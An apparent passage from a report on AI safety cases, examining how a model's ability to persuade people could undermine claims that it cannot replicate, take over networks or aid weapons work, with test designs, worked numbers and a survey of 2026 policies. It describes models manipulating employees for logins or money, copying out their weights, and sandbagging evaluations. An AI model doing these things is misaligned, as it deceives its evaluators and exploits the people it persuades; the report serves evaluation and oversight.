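Technical ability can also weaken an inability claim without any persuasion. In AISI's December network test, which involved nobody to persuade, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. A claim based on the older model's failure would have been wrong about the newer one even if both were very bad at persuasion.

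Capability and persuasion can also reinforce each other. A more capable model can find more people to approach and make better use of what they give it. For example, a model that can't install itself on a server has little use for four thousand dollars. Persuasion may therefore matter most for a model that can almost carry out a plan on its own, since a much weaker model couldn't use the help and a much stronger one might not need it.

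Dung and Mai mention an extreme case in which an AI's intelligence and its tools are hard to separate. If a superintelligent chatbot had no agency of its own, its intelligence might still let it manipulate people into giving it more tools.

A developer that includes both causes in its estimate could count the same risk twice. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is unusually capable and a 5% chance that it is unusually persuasive. If only unusually capable models are unusually persuasive, the chance that the model is at least one of these is still 5%, rather than almost 10%.

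Comparing an older model with a newer one usually can't separate the two causes, because the newer model may be better at both persuasion and technical work. Comparing the same model with and without money, an account or a helper is more informative.

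## Whether to assess the claims jointly, and how

A joint assessment judges several inability claims together and states which assumptions they share and what could make them fail at the same time. This takes extra work, but developers could avoid much of it by giving models more resources during tests. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan even with a million dollars, a verified account and plenty of computers, it hardly matters whether it could persuade people to provide them, and the developer can go on judging each claim separately.

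### Giving the model the resource

Resource-granted tests follow this reasoning by giving the model a resource outright, so that its ability to obtain the resource doesn't affect the result. For the model in the main example, evaluators would pay for the server and open the cloud account, then see whether the model could keep itself running for three months.

If the model fails even with the resources evaluators gave it, persuasion is irrelevant only if the model could not have obtained more than that. This is still a claim about persuasion, but it is much easier to support. For example, if a model has already failed with $1 million, evaluators don't need to know whether it could raise $500 or $5,000.

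Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs. More money would change little for such a team, so a claim that a model falls short of this threshold doesn't depend on the model being bad at raising money.

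Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its corresponding level by the help a model gives to "low to medium resourced actors". Evaluators who use that definition have to decide how to treat an actor who starts with little money but could raise more with the model's help.

Evaluators can supply some resources much more easily than others. The entries in this table are judgments.

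| Resource | Can evaluators supply it? | How reality may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, as a budget | Donations may arrive late or stop |
| Computers | Yes | A hosting company may shut them down |
| Verified account | Yes, if the provider agrees | The provider may close it |
| Network login | Yes, on a test network | The owner may notice and change the password |
| Expert advice | Partly, by hiring an expert | The rarest experts may refuse |
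| Willing insider | Only by having someone play the part | A real insider may hesitate, or suggest a better plan |
| Trusted relationship | Only by simulating one | Real trust may take months to build |

An evaluator who plays an insider can do everything the model asks. This makes the test stricter than reality in one way, because most real accomplices would sometimes refuse. But a real insider also knows which manager approves requests without reading them, and might tell the model before it asks. An evaluator who only follows instructions wouldn't provide this kind of help.

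Generous tests also produce false alarms. A model may succeed with resources that it would never get, and the developer then loses an inability claim even though the model is safe with the resources it has. Some plans take little skill once the model has the resource. If evaluators hand over the main administrator's password, for example, even a short script could take over the network, so a model's success would be very little evidence of its capability.

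Joint assessment is most useful for inability claims where the model fails without a resource and succeeds with it. In those cases, the developer has to assess how likely the model is to obtain the resource through persuasion.

### Finding the failure level

Evaluators can repeat a test with different amounts of the resources that an inability claim assumes the model lacks, from none to all of them, to find the amount at which the claim fails.

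Suppose the example model never lasts three months on $2,000 a month, usually does on $4,000, and always does on $8,000. The developer can then claim inability up to $2,000 a month, but should say that it has shown nothing about amounts between $2,000 and $4,000. Readers can compare the $2,000 limit with real cases, such as the uncomfortably close $1,984 that the AI Village's agents raised for charity in 30 days in 2025.

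This method needs more test runs, but it raises few ethical problems because it needs no human participants. The developer reports a measured amount rather than a guessed probability, which avoids false precision but leaves out how likely the model is to reach that amount.

Combinations of resources are harder to assess. In the main example, $4,000 and an account are each useless without the other. Testing four resources at three levels each would mean 81 combinations, or 810 runs if each were tested ten times. Evaluators could save time by testing a few realistic packages, such as what a rich donor, a careless employee or a helpful customer might provide.

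A failure level can also go out of date. If the price of the hardware halves, the example model will need only $2,000 a month, even if it is no more capable or persuasive than before. The developer should record the prices it assumed and repeat the calculation when they change.

### Making one claim about persuasion

Once a developer knows the failure levels, it can make a single claim about what the model could obtain by persuading people, and base its other claims on it. For example, it might claim a less than 2% chance that the model could raise more than $1,000 a month or get someone to open an account for it. The claim about running independently would then explicitly depend on this one, as would any other claim that assumes the model has little money.

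Engineers already organize safety cases in a similar way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes it as typical practice to combine safety cases for separate components within one overarching case. A checklist by Barrett and colleagues also has developers check that the assumptions in individual safety cases are compatible. A shared claim would make this check easier. If one team assumes the model has no insider and another finds that employees often give it their passwords, both teams should notice the conflict.

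Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage of development, such as by writing a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another and reviewers should judge the system as a whole. Much the same reasoning applies to threats that share a resource assumption.

A shared claim could also save money, since one good study of persuasion may cost less than a weak study for each threat. But the developer can't reduce persuasion to a single score. In the petition experiment, success at changing opinions was a poor predictor of success at getting signatures, so the shared claim needs separate evidence on whether the model can persuade people to provide money, accounts, passwords and advocacy.

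If the shared claim is wrong, all the claims that rely on it may fail together. This was already true when each claim depended on the same unstated assumption. Stating the assumption doesn't remove the weakness, but it does help reviewers find it.

### Showing that a model cannot persuade people

To support such a claim for models that work inside an AI company, Dassanayake and colleagues propose safety cases that deal with manipulation explicitly. In their example, the claim that a model will not copy its own weights out of the company has one branch for cyberattacks and another for manipulation. They count bribes, threats and even sound arguments as manipulation, so their proposal covers persuasion in general.

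They describe a direct argument and an indirect one. For the direct argument, evaluators first overcome the model's reluctance to manipulate people, perhaps by using a version without safety training or by training it further. The model then tries to manipulate human participants in realistic situations. One possible pass mark is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task.

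That standard is demanding because the developer needs about 4,600 participants for each task, even if all of them resist. It may also be too lenient. If a model succeeds exactly 0.1% of the time and can ask 500 employees once each, it has a 39% chance of persuading at least one, assuming they decide independently. The pass mark should therefore depend on how many people the model could approach.

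The indirect argument is that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three such abilities: situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what people believe and want). Developers can test these with question sets, so the indirect argument is cheaper to make and raises fewer ethical problems.

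It is also weaker, as Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge, because the list might not cover every way to manipulate someone. GPT-4o's supporters got the model restored, with no sign that it had planned their campaign. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticizes a similar argument in a safety case about scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims. The argument was that harm could not arise without stealth and situational awareness, but that part of the case did not prove that every path to harm required them. The full case dealt with this problem by listing the paths and adding safeguards.

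A model might also underperform on purpose, which would itself be a way of manipulating the evaluators. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest watching for sudden improvements when the setting changes. Evaluators could also add noise to the model's weights, since a model that is holding back may improve at first, whereas one that lacks the ability should only get worse. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that these methods need more research before a safety case can fully rely on them.

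### Trials with consenting participants

Dassanayake and colleagues also outline a trial that would come closer to a real attack. A participant does ordinary office work, such as debugging code, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant has a hidden task that it can complete only if the participant does something for it, such as revealing a password or running a command that needs special permission. This action must seem harmful enough that the participant needs persuading, but not so harmful that they would never agree. The trial can end as soon as the participant takes the action, before any harm follows.

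People are harder to manipulate when they know a study is about manipulation, so participants should not know about the assistant's hidden task. An ethics board still has to approve the study. Participants can consent to a study that withholds some details, and the researchers can explain those details afterward. Google DeepMind (2026) debriefed participants in this way in its own manipulation study, which randomly assigned them to groups and measured their behavior as well as their attitudes.

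Some kinds of persuasion can't ethically be tested on people, even with their consent. For example, an ethics board would probably not let a model blackmail participants with real secrets. Dassanayake and colleagues want separate evidence for each type of manipulation, so developers would have to rely on simulations or indirect arguments for the worst types.

Their trial ends after a single action, so it can't show whether one success leads to another. An end-to-end trial would run the whole plan. Evaluators might recruit 20 people to work together for a week as a made-up company and give the model a plan that requires a login, a cloud account and money. They could then see whether an employee who provides the login also recommends the model to the person who controls the budget.

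Because colleagues influence one another, each team of 20 counts as one result. A trial with 30 teams would require 600 people, and if the model failed with every team, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success was below about 10%. End-to-end trials are therefore better for discovering how a plan might work than for showing that it would almost never work.

### Putting numbers on the result

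A developer could combine all this evidence in a probability model that includes persuasion as a common cause, as in the earlier calculations, but believable numbers for the model would be hard to find.

Barrett and colleagues studied one part of the cyberattack template. They gave its three main claims illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for doubts about the reasoning that connected them. Multiplying all the confidences, including those in the reasoning, gave about 20% for the whole part. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. They expect it would be extremely difficult to reach the 99.3% confidence needed in each component.

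They also found that a more thorough argument can score worse. If a developer divides a large step into several smaller, better-supported ones, each new step adds some doubt, which these methods always subtract from the score. Barrett and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, which let the probability of one claim depend on others, could avoid some of these problems. Such a network could include persuasion as a common cause, but the developer would have to estimate many more probabilities.

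Barrett and colleagues propose getting some of these estimates from language models that simulate a panel of experts. This would make the process easier to repeat and inspect. It could also introduce a new common cause of error, since models with similar training may overlook the same things.

They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method they used, recommend such numbers mainly for less critical systems. That is a serious objection to using a single figure to decide whether a model might cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one to using a probability model to find out which assumption matters most.

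### Applying the methods to one model

Suppose that the developer in the main example makes three claims. It says that its model could not run itself independently, could not take over the company's own network, and could not replace a rare expert in developing a novel weapon. The evaluators begin with resource-granted tests and get these invented results:

| Claim | Without extra resources | With the resource granted | Failure level | Next step |
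|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not run independently | Fails | Lasts three months with money and an account | An account and between $2,000 and $4,000 a month | Assess jointly |
| Could not take over the company's network | Fails | Succeeds in 7 of 10 runs with an employee's login | One login | Assess jointly |
| Could not replace a rare weapons expert | Fails | Still fails with a rich team of recent PhDs | Not found | Assess separately |

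"Fails" means the model doesn't manage to carry out the plan. The weapons claim still holds under the generous test, so the developer can leave it out of the persuasion study. A team might still recruit a rare expert, but then it would have little need for a model to replace one.

The other two claims rely on the same claim about persuasion. For the network, the developer wants 95% confidence that the model has less than a 5% chance of getting a login. If the participants resemble real employees, everyone decides independently, and the model asks each person once, then a trial in which nobody gives in needs about 58 participants for every employee whose login would be enough.

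With 400 such employees, it would need more than 23,000 participants, who would cost over $1.1 million at $50 each. If the company changed its network so that only five administrators had a useful login, about 290 participants would be enough, and they would cost under $90,000 even at $300 each for professional administrators. The developer could therefore make its claim easier to test by reducing the number of people who can grant access, which would also make the network safer.

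Feakins and colleagues describe a British principle that can help a developer decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. The developer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer could use this principle to justify skipping the $1.1 million trial, but would find it harder to justify not restricting the logins.

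Finally, the developer builds a small probability model to estimate the chance that each claim is wrong, first for an AI model that is bad at persuasion and then for one that is good at it.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong if the model is bad at persuasion | Chance it is wrong if the model is good at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Could not run independently | 0.5% | 50% |
| Could not take over the company's network | 2% | 40% |
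| Could not replace a rare weapons expert | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one of the three | 2.6% | 70% |

The last row assumes that the claims are independent once we know how persuasive the model is. The developer doesn't know how persuasive it is, and puts the chance that it is good at persuasion between 0.5% and 10%. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is then between 2.9% and 9.3%. Reporting only the midpoint, 6.1%, would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

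But suppose that the company will release the model only if the overall chance is below 5%. The overall chance stays below 5% as long as the chance of the model being good at persuasion is below about 3.6%. The company then needs evidence about whether that chance is above or below 3.6%, which is much easier to get than an exact probability. The 3.6% threshold depends on guesses. If the 50% in the table were 20%, the threshold would be 4.9%, and if it were 80%, the threshold would be 2.8%. A trial that put the chance of the model being good at persuasion near 3% would therefore settle little, whereas one that put it below 1% would support release under all three guesses.

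The calculation still leaves out anything nobody thought to include. Barrett and colleagues recommend that, after internal critics review the safety case, outsiders also review it to look for flaws. An outside reviewer might ask whether the five administrators all use the model as their own assistant, which would give it months to earn their trust.

### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union each treat persuasion differently. None clearly requires a developer to check whether a model's persuasiveness would weaken the other inability claims made about it.

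When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through other measures, including its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Most of these measures are aimed at people who use a model to influence others, rather than at a model that asks someone for a password. The Model Spec could discourage a model from asking, but it can't support a claim that the model would fail if it tried.

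Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its research categories, which cover risks that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Those categories include autonomous replication, for which a model might well need to persuade people to give it money or accounts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a section on "holistic risk assessment", but it is in a chapter on choosing which risks to focus on.

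Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to add to severe harm. The company classes this as a misuse risk and focuses on large-scale harm. A model that could persuade one administrator in 500 to share a password might fall far below the level and still invalidate an inability claim.

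The same framework describes skill at AI research as a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could contribute to several kinds of harm. Google DeepMind could treat persuasion the same way but so far has not. It considers a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's levels, even if the model is just below several of them.

Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. Its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, requires regular risk reports that assess each threat and then the overall risk. These reports would be a natural place to discuss shared assumptions, but the policy does not mention interactions between threats. Anthropic may also divide a report among outside reviewers with different expertise. If it did, the reviewer of the weapons section might never see a persuasion result from another section.

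Anthropic considers manipulation a threat to the evidence behind its risk assessments. Once models do much of the research for these assessments, it wants analysts to consider carefully whether the models have manipulated the results.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a joint assessment. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following its safety chapter must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also lists the ability to persuade or deceive as a possible source of other risks. Companies must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but they have to work out for themselves how the risks combine.

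| Rules | Persuasion or manipulation | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Outside the framework | Holistic assessment helps choose which risks to track |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Exploratory level for large-scale misuse | Judges models against separate levels |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Requires an overall assessment but does not mention interactions |
| EU code, July 2025 | One of four risks that companies must assess | Companies must judge the overall risk but choose their own method |

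A developer can go further than these rules. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case should justify the developer's thresholds as well as show that the model is below them. A developer that followed this advice would have to explain why a model just below the thresholds for hacking, replication and manipulation is still safe when it can use all three abilities together.
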